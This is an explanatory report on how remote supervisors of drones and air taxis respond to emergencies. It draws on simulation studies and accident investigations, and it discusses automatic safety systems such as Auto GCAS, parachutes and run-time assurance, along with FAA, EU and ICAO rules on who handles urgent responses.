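The study can fit the queueing model because the arrival rate depends on how often each aircraft needs help as well as on the number of aircraft. Each air taxi in the NASA model needed a radio call about every three and a half minutes. If each of the 76 delivery drones needed 14 seconds of attention once an hour, utilisation would be about 0.30, almost the same as with four air taxis. Wing says automation completes its flights from start to finish while operators monitor the whole system and respond only as needed. DRONELIFE (2026) reports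 from a meeting of NASA's m:N working group that communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did.

Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to test conditions they did expect to affect performance, such as a larger area or more varied geography. In a separate project, described in Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025), certified pilots had fewer aircraft but more tasks. Each supervised four large simulated aircraft over a wildfire while carrying out spoken orders from the person coordinating the aircraft and keeping clear of other traffic. The pilots managed successfully even in complex situations, but they performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at the same time from places far apart.

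## Accident reports in which remote intervention came late or went wrong

The supervisors in these trials watched simulated aircraft, and researchers decided in advance when each emergency would begin. After a real accident, investigators use flight data, video and interviews to try to establish when the fault began, when the first sign of it reached the ground, when someone acted and when it became too late to act. A remote crew can use only the time between the first sign reaching the ground and the point when it is too late to act. In the accidents described here, that time ranged from almost nothing to about nine minutes.

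### Broken propellers

Vertical Aerospace's VX4 prototype was flying at walking pace 30 feet (9 metres) above a runway, with one of its eight motors already off for the test, when a propeller blade came off. According to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report *VA-1X, G-EVTL* (2024), the blade separated at 07:15:47 on 9 August 2023, and the aircraft hit the ground about three seconds later. It was descending at 5.9 metres per second, about twice the speed its landing gear could withstand.

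The crew was very well placed to respond, with a remote pilot flying the VX4, a second pilot watching it directly, and engineers nearby following its telemetry live. But three seconds is about how long NASA's pilots took to approve a command that software had already entered, and the VX4's pilot had no command ready to approve. Nothing in the recordings could have warned the crew before the blade came off.

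The flight computers did respond in time, with mixed results. They restarted the motor that the pilot had switched off and kept the aircraft roughly level all the way down. But for about a second they overestimated the speed of the damaged propeller, and they slowed two others to keep the aircraft in balance. The damaged propeller also broke its mounting, which tore the wiring and left two more motors without thrust. The manufacturer's 36 improvements include changes to the flight control software, data network and wire routing.

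A remote pilot could not have prevented the crash. The last chance to prevent it probably came before take-off, when an inspector with a scanner might have done so. The blade's outer shell could stay on with only about 5% of its glued area intact, so the AAIB thinks the glue had been failing gradually over earlier flights. When the manufacturer scanned two spare blades, it found gaps in the glue throughout both.

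The remote pilot of an air taxi prototype from Joby Aviation had more height to work with, but lost control while the aircraft was still far above the ground. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a test on 16 February 2022 in which the pilot dived the aircraft to 181 knots, beyond its expected operating conditions. At about 8,900 feet, one propeller began to vibrate and lost a blade, which struck the propeller beside it. The aircraft then rolled into an inverted dive and broke up.

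Joby reviewed the cockpit video frame by frame. The propeller looked normal seconds before it failed, and the angle of the failing blade became visibly wrong only about 0.07 seconds before the blade came off. Three more blades came off the same propeller within a couple of seconds.

With hindsight, there seems to have been more warning than this. An onboard recorder captured vibration growing rapidly before the blade came off. On earlier flights, the mechanism that tilts that propeller had also moved more, and carried higher loads, than its counterpart on the other wing. But Joby had not predicted such strong vibration in cruise, and earlier inspections had found nothing unusual enough to take the blade out of service. The time available was long if counted from those earlier flights, but probably a few seconds at most if counted from the first sign that the remote pilot could have recognised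 as an emergency.

### Commands that caused the crash

In two other accidents, the aircraft was able to keep flying until its crew gave it the wrong command.

On the night of 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, a large uncrewed aeroplane, over southern Arizona. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, normally one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Flying's *Pilot Tricks by Remote Control* explains that the same lever on a console controls the fuel in pilot mode and the camera's iris in camera mode.

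The pilot's console locked up, so the pilot transferred control to the camera operator's console. The NTSB found that the pilot had not followed the checklist for the transfer. The transfer shut the fuel valve, the engine lost all power, and the aircraft crashed near Nogales at about 03:50.

The pilot's response to a fault in the ground station created the emergency in the air. According to Aviation Accident Summaries, moving the lever forward on the pilot's console opens the fuel valve. Doing so might therefore have been the first step in undoing the mistake, but only if the pilot realised why the engine had stopped while there was still enough height to restart it. A faster response to the frozen console would not have helped, but the pilot could probably have avoided the emergency by taking longer over the checklist.

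The pilot had 3,571 flight hours but only 27 on this type of aircraft, according to the NTSB's factual report. Customs and Border Protection had approved the pilot to fly it only if an instructor was in the ground station, but no instructor was there. The NTSB also listed repeated, unresolved console lockups as a contributing factor.

On 13 June 2018, a British Army Watchkeeper surveillance drone touched down too far along the runway at Aberporth in Wales and veered to the right. Its computer did not detect that it had landed, so near the end of the runway it abandoned the landing, increased power and began to climb. The pilot cut the engine at a height of 12 metres. Forces News reports that the drone glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond its intended landing point.

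The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted version of the inquiry report after a freedom of information request. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident".

The computer was wrong about the landing, but climbing was a reasonable way to recover. If the pilot had done nothing, the drone would probably have flown away from the runway and been able to try again. Cutting the engine would have made sense while the drone was still rolling towards the end of the runway, but the pilot cut it once the drone was in the air and needed the engine to stay there. This is a particular danger when an aircraft acts first and informs its supervisor afterwards, because the supervisor's command may suit what the aircraft was doing a few seconds ago but not what it is doing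 now.

A ground station could reject an engine-cut command above a certain height, or ask the pilot to confirm it. But crews also need a way to stop an aircraft that no longer responds to their control, and delaying or refusing the cut could then be dangerous.

### A kill switch that did nothing

The crew of the Alauda Airspeeder had such a command, but it did not work. This 95-kilogram, four-rotor drone was a scale model of a planned racing aircraft. Its makers demonstrated it to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England on 4 July 2019. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) gives the sequence of events.

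1. Just over a minute after take-off, the drone levelled off without a command. The remote pilot realised that he had lost control and immediately told the colleague beside him, whose job was to operate the kill switch.
2. The colleague tried the switch, which was meant to stop all four motors. It had no effect, and the drone began to climb.
3. The pilot told the guests to take cover and warned the aerodrome's operations manager. The tower then informed air traffic control that the drone might enter the airspace above.
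4. After about four and a half minutes, the battery ran down at roughly 8,000 feet, where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. The drone fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses.

The crew noticed the problem, understood it and chose the right command with little delay. The failure occurred between the laptop on the ground and the motors. The kill switch used a separate battery and radio frequency from the flight controls, and the crew had tested it successfully before the flight. But its radio link was one-way, so the crew could not tell whether it was still connected until they tried to use it.

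The drone was also wired so that its motors kept running unless the kill switch actively cut power to the flight controller, so a dead switch left the drone flying. If the pilot's own link failed, the drone was designed to level itself and hold its last throttle setting. If that setting gave slightly more thrust than the drone needed to hover, it would climb until its battery ran out. The drone had no satellite navigation and could not return by itself.

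A kill switch wired the opposite way would stop the motors whenever it lost its signal. That would probably have brought the Airspeeder down inside the aerodrome, but it could also bring down a working drone because of a brief radio fault. The designer has to choose how long the signal can be lost before the motors stop, just as with the delay before an aircraft's control link is treated as lost.

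The kill command was most useful in the first seconds, when the drone was low and close to the runway. As it climbed, it drifted towards the edge of Chichester, where stopping the motors might have done more harm than good. The warnings were useful for longer. They gave the guests time to get indoors and kept other aircraft out of the way, though they had no effect on the drone itself.

### Two delivery drones and one crane

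On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, an accident much like the invented example of the drone and the crane. The times below come from unofficial copies of the NTSB's factual records, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) for the first drone and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) for the second.

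| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | A construction crew raises the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet (46 metres) from the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58:04 | It begins to fall from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Its data stop |

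Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up soon after the morning scan, so the next scan was several hours away. Neither record mentions an alert to a remote pilot before impact or a command from one, so it is unclear whether the first drone detected the crane at all. If it did not, nothing would have prompted its supervisor to respond, so there was no deadline to meet.

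There was more time to prevent the second collision. Seven minutes and 22 seconds passed between the end of the first drone's data and the second drone's departure, and another minute and 39 seconds passed before the second drone began to fall. Even the ship's masters, who needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, would have had time to stop the second drone from departing.

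The problem was more likely a lack of information than slow reactions. The crane's operator felt the first impact and was still assessing it when the second drone struck. A supervisor at a desk might have seen only that a drone had stopped sending data, which could also mean a radio fault. But pausing departures would have been a sensible response to either a crash or a radio fault, so the supervisor would not have needed to know about the crane. Wing's pilots practised this kind of fleet-wide command for bad weather. The records do not show whether Amazon's staff considered it.

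Amazon had lost two MK30s within minutes of each other once before, during tests at Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that one of them misjudged its height after a software update and lost engine power in flight. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the first drone lost power at 217 feet and the second at 183 feet four minutes later.

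Without air resistance, falls from those heights would take 3.7 and 3.4 seconds. A supervisor could not have saved either drone once its motors had stopped. The four minutes between the crashes might have been enough to stop the second flight if someone had realised that both drones had the same fault. That was harder to recognise at the time than in hindsight, because a broken part on the first drone alone could also have explained its crash.

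A shared cause can affect aircraft one after another rather than all at once, as it did in both pairs of accidents. The first loss is then a warning, and the supervisor has minutes to act on the remaining aircraft.

Later crashes may add little evidence about remote supervisors, because the NTSB does not investigate all of them. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the agency left the investigation to the FAA after an Amazon MK30 drone hit an internet cable in Waco.

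### Missing rescues and uncertain mishap rates

None of these investigations describes a remote crew that saved its aircraft. The closest to a good outcome is an AAIB case discussed in *The Swiss cheese strikes again*, by the British aviation safety reporting programme CHIRP. A remote pilot at West Wales Airport noticed that the engine had stopped. The aircraft flew on briefly and came down just outside the airfield with minor damage. It had also lost all electrical power, so a command from the ground is unlikely to have limited the damage.

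Investigators mostly write about failures, so the lack of rescues in their reports is weak evidence that rescues are rare. Suppose supervisors face 100 emergencies and investigators report only the failures. There would be ten reports if the supervisors saved 90 of the aircraft and 100 if they saved none, but someone who read only a handful could not tell which case they came from. Readers could estimate a success rate only if operators published how often an alert required intervention, how often the supervisor responded and what happened next.

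Mishap rates have a similar problem with the denominator. Forces News reports that five of the 54 Watchkeepers had crashed, or about 9% of the fleet. The loss rate per flight hour depends on how much the aircraft flew. An average of 100 hours per aircraft would mean one loss in 1,080 flight hours, while an average of 1,000 would mean one in 10,800. The 9% figure also does not separate human from technical causes, so it does not show how often a crew's actions led to a loss.

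Military accident figures need particular care because crews have often flown these aircraft by hand. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A crash* describes the crash of a Reaper, a military version of the Predator B, on take-off in February 2024 while a pilot and a sensor operator were flying it remotely. A supervisor who only chooses from a menu of commands cannot mishandle a take-off in that way. The 2018 Watchkeeper crash is more relevant to supervised flight because the computer was controlling the landing and the pilot overrode it.

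Accidents are hard to sort by cause, even with a complete list. Investigators of two Watchkeeper crashes in 2017 found significant shortcomings in the flight control system and in cold-weather operation, which suggests technical causes. But Janes reports that Richard Felton, a former head of the UK's Defence Safety Authority, also criticised the manufacturer and the ministry for making the aircraft disproportionately complex for the people who flew it. The Nogales crash likewise combined a skipped checklist with a faulty console and two levers that looked the same but did different things.

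In February 2025, Amazon was testing the automatic emergency landing of its MK30 drone at Pendleton and had deliberately put a cart in the delivery area. When an employee flew another drone overhead, the MK30 detected it, descended and hit the cart. After coming to rest, it made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) does not mention an alert or a command from the remote pilot. It gives the probable cause as the uncrewed aircraft system's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, but classifies one finding under "Personnel issues", as aircraft control by the pilot. A database could therefore count the crash as technical or as human error, depending on whether it sorts by probable cause or by that finding.

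## Tests and rules that assign urgent responses to the aircraft

The Amazon drone at Pendleton detected another drone overhead and began to descend by itself. Engineers let an aircraft act on its own when a supervisor would respond too late. The supervisor can then have one of three roles: learning what the aircraft has done, vetoing the action before it starts, or deciding what happens next once the aircraft has made itself temporarily safe.

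### The time each arrangement needs

If haze hides the crane in the earlier example until the drone is 300 metres away, the drone has 15 seconds before it reaches the crane. It needs 2 of those seconds to confirm the obstacle and 6 to brake.

| Supervisor's role | Condition | Crane at 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| Informed afterwards | detection + manoeuvre ≤ time budget | 8 s needed, 15 s available |
| Can veto | detection + veto window + manoeuvre ≤ time budget | Window of 7 s at most, including 2 s of link delay |
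| Decides what happens next | human response ≤ time the aircraft can stay safe | About 4 minutes, with the hovering drone's battery from the earlier example |

The veto is useless here because the supervisor has only 5 seconds after the link delay to read the plan, judge it and object. The quickest of the ten responses in the original example took 9 seconds. A veto takes about as long as an order because the supervisor has to notice and understand the same situation.

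If the drone brakes first and the supervisor then chooses a new route, only the braking is urgent. This works as long as the drone can reach a state it can maintain, such as a hover.

One aircraft can therefore need different arrangements for different tasks. An FAA framework for aircraft automation likewise treats specific tasks, rather than the whole aircraft, as automated, and states that a broad term such as "autonomous aircraft" does not help to set requirements.

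### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how software uses the jet's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the jet is about to crash. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to act but can override the system.

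The system waits until the last moment. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, says that it should activate only when this is necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. The geometry shows why an automatic system can wait so long. A jet that dives at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. In a pull-up at 5 g, 1 g offsets the weight and the other 4 bend the path, so the radius of the turn and the height lost are roughly

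*r = v² / (4g) ≈ 1,020 m*

*height lost = r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m*

If the jet must first spend a second rolling upright, it needs about 240 metres in all. If a person took 8.5 seconds to respond, the remote pilots' average for a traffic warning, the jet would need another 850 metres. A warning early enough to allow for that delay would sound almost constantly on a low-level flight, and pilots would soon learn to ignore it.

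Before the system entered service, testers at Edwards Air Force Base flew 141 hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some of them over the Sierra Nevada, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is about 11 recoveries an hour, far more often than any person faces a real emergency. Even if all 1,600 succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 500.

In service, the system has saved pilots who could not have responded. Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot in Arizona who lost consciousness in a hard turn. The jet rolled upright and began to climb, and the student woke up and pulled harder. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) relays a report that one rescue of an unconscious pilot was the fourth confirmed save. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* describes the rescue of an F-22 pilot who became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

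Sources differ slightly on how many aircraft and pilots the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The laboratory also says that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

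These counts have the opposite bias to accident reports, because they include only successes. They don't show how many jets crashed despite the system, or how often it pulled up when there was no danger. But each save is strong evidence that the pilot was out of time, since the system acts only when a crash is imminent.

The method can also fail when its data is outdated or wrong. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. A drone with a similar system would not avoid a crane that went up that morning, like the one in Tolleson. An error in the position data could cause the drone to pull up needlessly or fail to pull up when it should.

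### Avoiding other aircraft without waiting for the pilot

ACAS Xu can also work without a pilot's approval if the autopilot carries out its resolution advisories directly. In the head-on encounter with detection at 1 kilometre, a drone that climbs at 1,000 feet per minute must start climbing within 4.8 seconds. If it takes 2 seconds to confirm the intruder and then climbs by itself, it starts with 2.8 seconds left.

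Automatic execution also suits the changing orders that pilots tended to ignore, because an autopilot can follow a new target heading every 5 seconds. But it will also follow a bad heading, so it could end up in the livelock that Stroeve and colleagues found, or avoid one aircraft by heading towards another, as in Rorie and Fern's encounters.

Fighter jets have the same problem when they fly close to both the ground and each other, because a sudden pull-up could take a jet into the path of an aircraft above. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, describes Auto ACAS, a system for avoiding collisions in the air, and Auto ICAS, which combines it with the ground-collision system, Auto GCAS. Two separate systems could give the aircraft opposite commands, whereas designers of a combined system can decide in advance what it does when avoiding one collision would lead to another.

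### Flying on after losing a rotor

Only automatic control can respond fast enough when a multirotor loses a rotor in hover. The small drone in the earlier example tilts 30 degrees in about 0.3 seconds. Under a constant turning force, the tilt grows with the square of time, so it reaches about 3 degrees after 0.1 seconds and 13 degrees after 0.2 seconds. The flight computer therefore has to detect the failure within roughly a tenth of a second.

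The flight computer can detect the loss of a rotor by comparing how the drone is rotating with how it should rotate at the current motor settings. If the difference matches the loss of one rotor, the computer switches to a set of rules for controlling the others. A quadrotor then has to fly on two rotors while it spins, so each of the two must produce double its normal thrust. A drone whose rotors cannot do this comes down anyway. Because a rotor's power rises faster than its thrust, the drone uses about 1.4 times as much power as in normal hover.

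A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none, because a computer that mistakes a faulty speed reading for a failed rotor will slow a healthy rotor and set the drone spinning. The VX4's computers made a similar but milder error. The drone also spins when the diagnosis is right, which makes camera images hard to read for both the supervisor and the software that tracks the ground. The supervisor can still help by choosing where the drone comes down, since that decision can be made over the next minute.

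### A simple monitor for complicated software

Software that plans routes or interprets camera images can be too complicated to check in every situation. Run-time assurance is a way to use such software safely. A much simpler program, the monitor, tracks the aircraft and switches control to an equally simple backup before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and backup work, whatever the complicated software does.

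Consider a drone that must not cross an airport boundary, with braking as its backup manoeuvre. At speed *v*, with a switching delay *t* and a deceleration *a*, the monitor has to take over at a distance of at least

*d = v·t + v² / (2a)*

At 15 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 45 metres to stop. A supervisor who took 15 seconds, plus 2 for the link, would have to start responding almost 300 metres from the boundary. If the drone often works close to the boundary, the supervisor would have to stop many flights that were never going to cross it, while the monitor can let them continue.

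Auto GCAS works the same way, except that it monitors the pilot instead of the complicated software. In both cases the guarantee depends on what the monitor can measure. If the monitor and the software it checks get their position from the same faulty receiver, both will be wrong. If the tailwind is stronger than the designers assumed, the drone will need more distance to stop than the monitor allows. The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back, or the drone may brake, speed up and brake again at the boundary until its battery runs low.

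### Parachutes and automatic landings

The table gives the rough minimum heights at which a parachute can open and slow a hovering drone that loses all thrust and cannot fall faster than 20 metres per second. The estimates are based on 0.3 seconds to detect the failure, 1.2 seconds for the parachute to open and 10 metres to slow down, plus 0.1 seconds of link delay if a person is involved.

| Who fires the parachute | Response time | Minimum height |
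|---|---|---|
| The drone | None | 20 m |
| A supervisor who approves a command already on the screen | 2.9 s | 72 m |
| A supervisor who responds as remote pilots did to a traffic warning | 8.5 s | 184 m |

Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, drones would fly no higher than 400 feet (122 metres) above the ground. If a remote supervisor had to trigger the parachute and took the average time for a considered response, it would deploy too late at any permitted height. A parachute that deploys automatically would work for most of a delivery flight, but not in the last few metres above a customer's garden.

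Parachutes also bring down healthy aircraft when they open by mistake. If a motor fails once in 10,000 flights, a parachute that works nine times in ten saves 90 drones per million flights. If it also opens by mistake once in 50,000 flights, it brings down 20 healthy drones, which is probably worth accepting. If it opens by mistake once in 5,000 flights, it brings down 200 and does more harm than good, unless a descent by parachute is much less dangerous than a crash. A drone under a parachute also drifts with the wind. If it sinks at 5 metres per second from 100 metres, it drifts 160 metres in a wind of 8 metres per second.

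An automatic landing has no fixed minimum height, but the aircraft must still have control, enough energy and a clear place to land. The drone at Pendleton had enough control and energy and still hit a cart, so an emergency landing can avoid a collision in the air but cause one on the ground. The risk is greatest for a system that treats every location as safe for landing. A descent from 100 metres at 3 metres per second takes 33 seconds. In that time, a supervisor with a camera view might steer the drone away from a playground, provided the drone starts descending without waiting for the supervisor.

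### Does automation only move the error?

People who distrust these systems can point out that automation moves human error from the pilot to the people who write the software, install the sensors and choose the thresholds, rather than removing it. The MCAS crashes support this, because the same mistaken assumption about pilots contributed to both. A software flaw also endangers more flights than a careless pilot does, because it is present in every aircraft that carries the software.

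All of this is true, but it's a weak argument for giving urgent responses back to a supervisor. Colleagues have months to find an engineer's mistake, and testers can repeat the same emergency 1,600 times, while a supervisor has a few seconds and one attempt. When an emergency leaves no time for a person to respond, a drone without the automation crashes even if the supervisor makes no mistake.

A system that acts before anyone can check it should compare several sensors, limit how far and how often it can act, and tell the crew what it is doing. Operators can also introduce new software on a few aircraft first, so that a flaw doesn't reach the whole fleet at once.

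Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argues that current designs hold people responsible while asking them to monitor for rare failures, a task they are fundamentally bad at (*Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Aerospace America, 2026). She objects to automation that "grabs the controls" and leaves people as passive overseers. She would prefer teams of people and machines that depend on each other and share responsibility, with automation that can explain its behaviour.

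Her criticism is right about supervisors who are supposed to catch the automation's mistakes, since the evidence on vigilance and startle gives little reason to expect that they will. Teamwork is a good aim when there is a storm on the route or the battery charge is falling. But the automation has to take control in the first second after a rotor stops, because there is no time to explain anything.

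### What makes a veto real

A company that claims a veto button on the screen keeps a person in control needs measurements to support that claim, and it can make them.

The veto window has to be long enough for the slow responses of supervisors who were busy with something else, so it shouldn't be based on the average response time of alert volunteers. The supervisor also needs information from a source other than the sensor that may be wrong. If a faulty radar falsely detects an aircraft ahead and the display shows it, the supervisor has every reason to agree. The veto also has to work when someone uses it, unlike the Airspeeder's kill switch.

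The most important test is to give supervisors a mixture of good and bad proposals without telling them which is which. Suppose the automation acts 100,000 times and is wrong once in 1,000. Supervisors stop 80% of the wrong actions but also 2% of the right ones. They prevent 80 mistakes and block 1,998 correct responses. If the two kinds of error do equal harm, the veto helps only if

*s·p > f·(1 − p)*

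where *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *s* the share of those that supervisors stop and *f* the share of correct actions that they also stop. With these numbers, supervisors would have to block fewer than one correct action in about 1,250. The better the automation becomes, the harder this is to achieve, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and just as many chances to interfere. The Watchkeeper pilot who cut the engine was, in effect, using a veto at the wrong time.

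These points apply differently to an override for a pilot on board, who can feel the manoeuvre and stop it within a second or two. A remote supervisor's veto makes most sense for actions that are slow and hard to undo, such as a landing in an unfamiliar place.

### What the rules require

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would give most of the urgent work to the aircraft. According to the FAA's *BVLOS* (beyond visual line of sight) *Fact Sheet*, drones would have technology to detect and avoid other "cooperating" aircraft automatically. The flight coordinators who supervise the drones would not need a pilot's certificate, and the FAA would review proposals to fly several drones at once on a case-by-case basis.

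DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes passages from the FAA's proposal that would let a coordinator do little by hand. The proposal would ban sticks, yokes, pedals, throttles and hand controllers with joysticks. It would allow buttons, knobs and touchscreens, but only for simple commands such as a change of speed, height or heading. A coordinator would need five hours of experience with the model of drone in the previous 12 months, and could work up to 50 hours a week and 14 hours a day, much longer than any of the experiments on remote supervision lasted.

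DroneXL also says that the proposal requires a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions do, so some drones could fly with nobody watching. The FAA's fact sheet says that operators with a certificate, which larger or riskier operations would need, must have a coordinator. Either way, the company would be mainly responsible under the law. Its operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all its drones without flying any of them.

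DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments, reports that industry groups and many operators objected to the ban on manual control. They argued that it would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground companies that rely on skilled pilots. Human intervention offers almost no protection against a lost rotor or a late head-on encounter. The objection is stronger where one pilot flies one drone and watches it closely, as on an inspection, because that pilot would lose a control they can use.

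The proposal may also give an urgent task to the wrong person. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions:

- the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative
- it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- the encounter is in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Class B or C)
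- the encounter is over the most densely populated areas

Elsewhere, the pilot of a light aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone. DLA Piper notes that the drones could not broadcast by ADS-B either, so the pilot would have to spot them by eye. A drone one metre across looks as big from a kilometre away as a one-millimetre object does from a metre away. In the head-on encounter, the pilot would have 11.8 seconds to see the drone, recognise it and turn. In January 2026, the FAA reopened comments for two weeks on right of way and on detect and avoid.

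The proposal's reporting requirements could improve the evidence about supervisors. Operators would have to report flight hours, unplanned and precautionary landings, and losses of control or communication. The FAA could then calculate how often these events occur per flight hour, which the accident reports do not allow. It would learn more if operators also had to report needless activations and emergencies in which a coordinator's command made a difference.

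These provisions may change, because the FAA had not issued the final rule as of 3 December 2026. AVweb reported that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the rule since 10 July and that the FAA had until 7 December to issue it. The FAA had missed its deadline for the proposal by almost a year.

European rules leave more of the choice to the operator. The EU's drone regulation, 2019/947, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. It bans such flights in the lowest-risk category and, in other categories, requires the operator to assign the pilot's duties to someone or something else. To get approval, operators usually follow SORA, a risk assessment from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities.

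SORA sets time limits for the machine's part of the response. A command must take effect within 5 seconds where encounters with crewed aircraft are unlikely, and within 3 seconds where they are more likely. Where encounters are unlikely, the drone must also be able to descend to about treetop height within a minute. A drone that takes the full minute to descend from 120 metres to 18 metres averages 1.7 metres per second. At that rate, it would drop only 20 metres in the 11.8 seconds of the head-on encounter, even if it started at once, but it needs to drop 30.

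The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) bases its standards for remotely piloted aircraft on international flights on having a licensed remote pilot. The standards don't cover autonomous aircraft, which ICAO treats as those whose pilot cannot intervene in the management of the flight. An aircraft that avoids a collision by itself and then accepts commands again can still count as remotely piloted, so the standards allow automation to act first and the pilot to decide what happens next.
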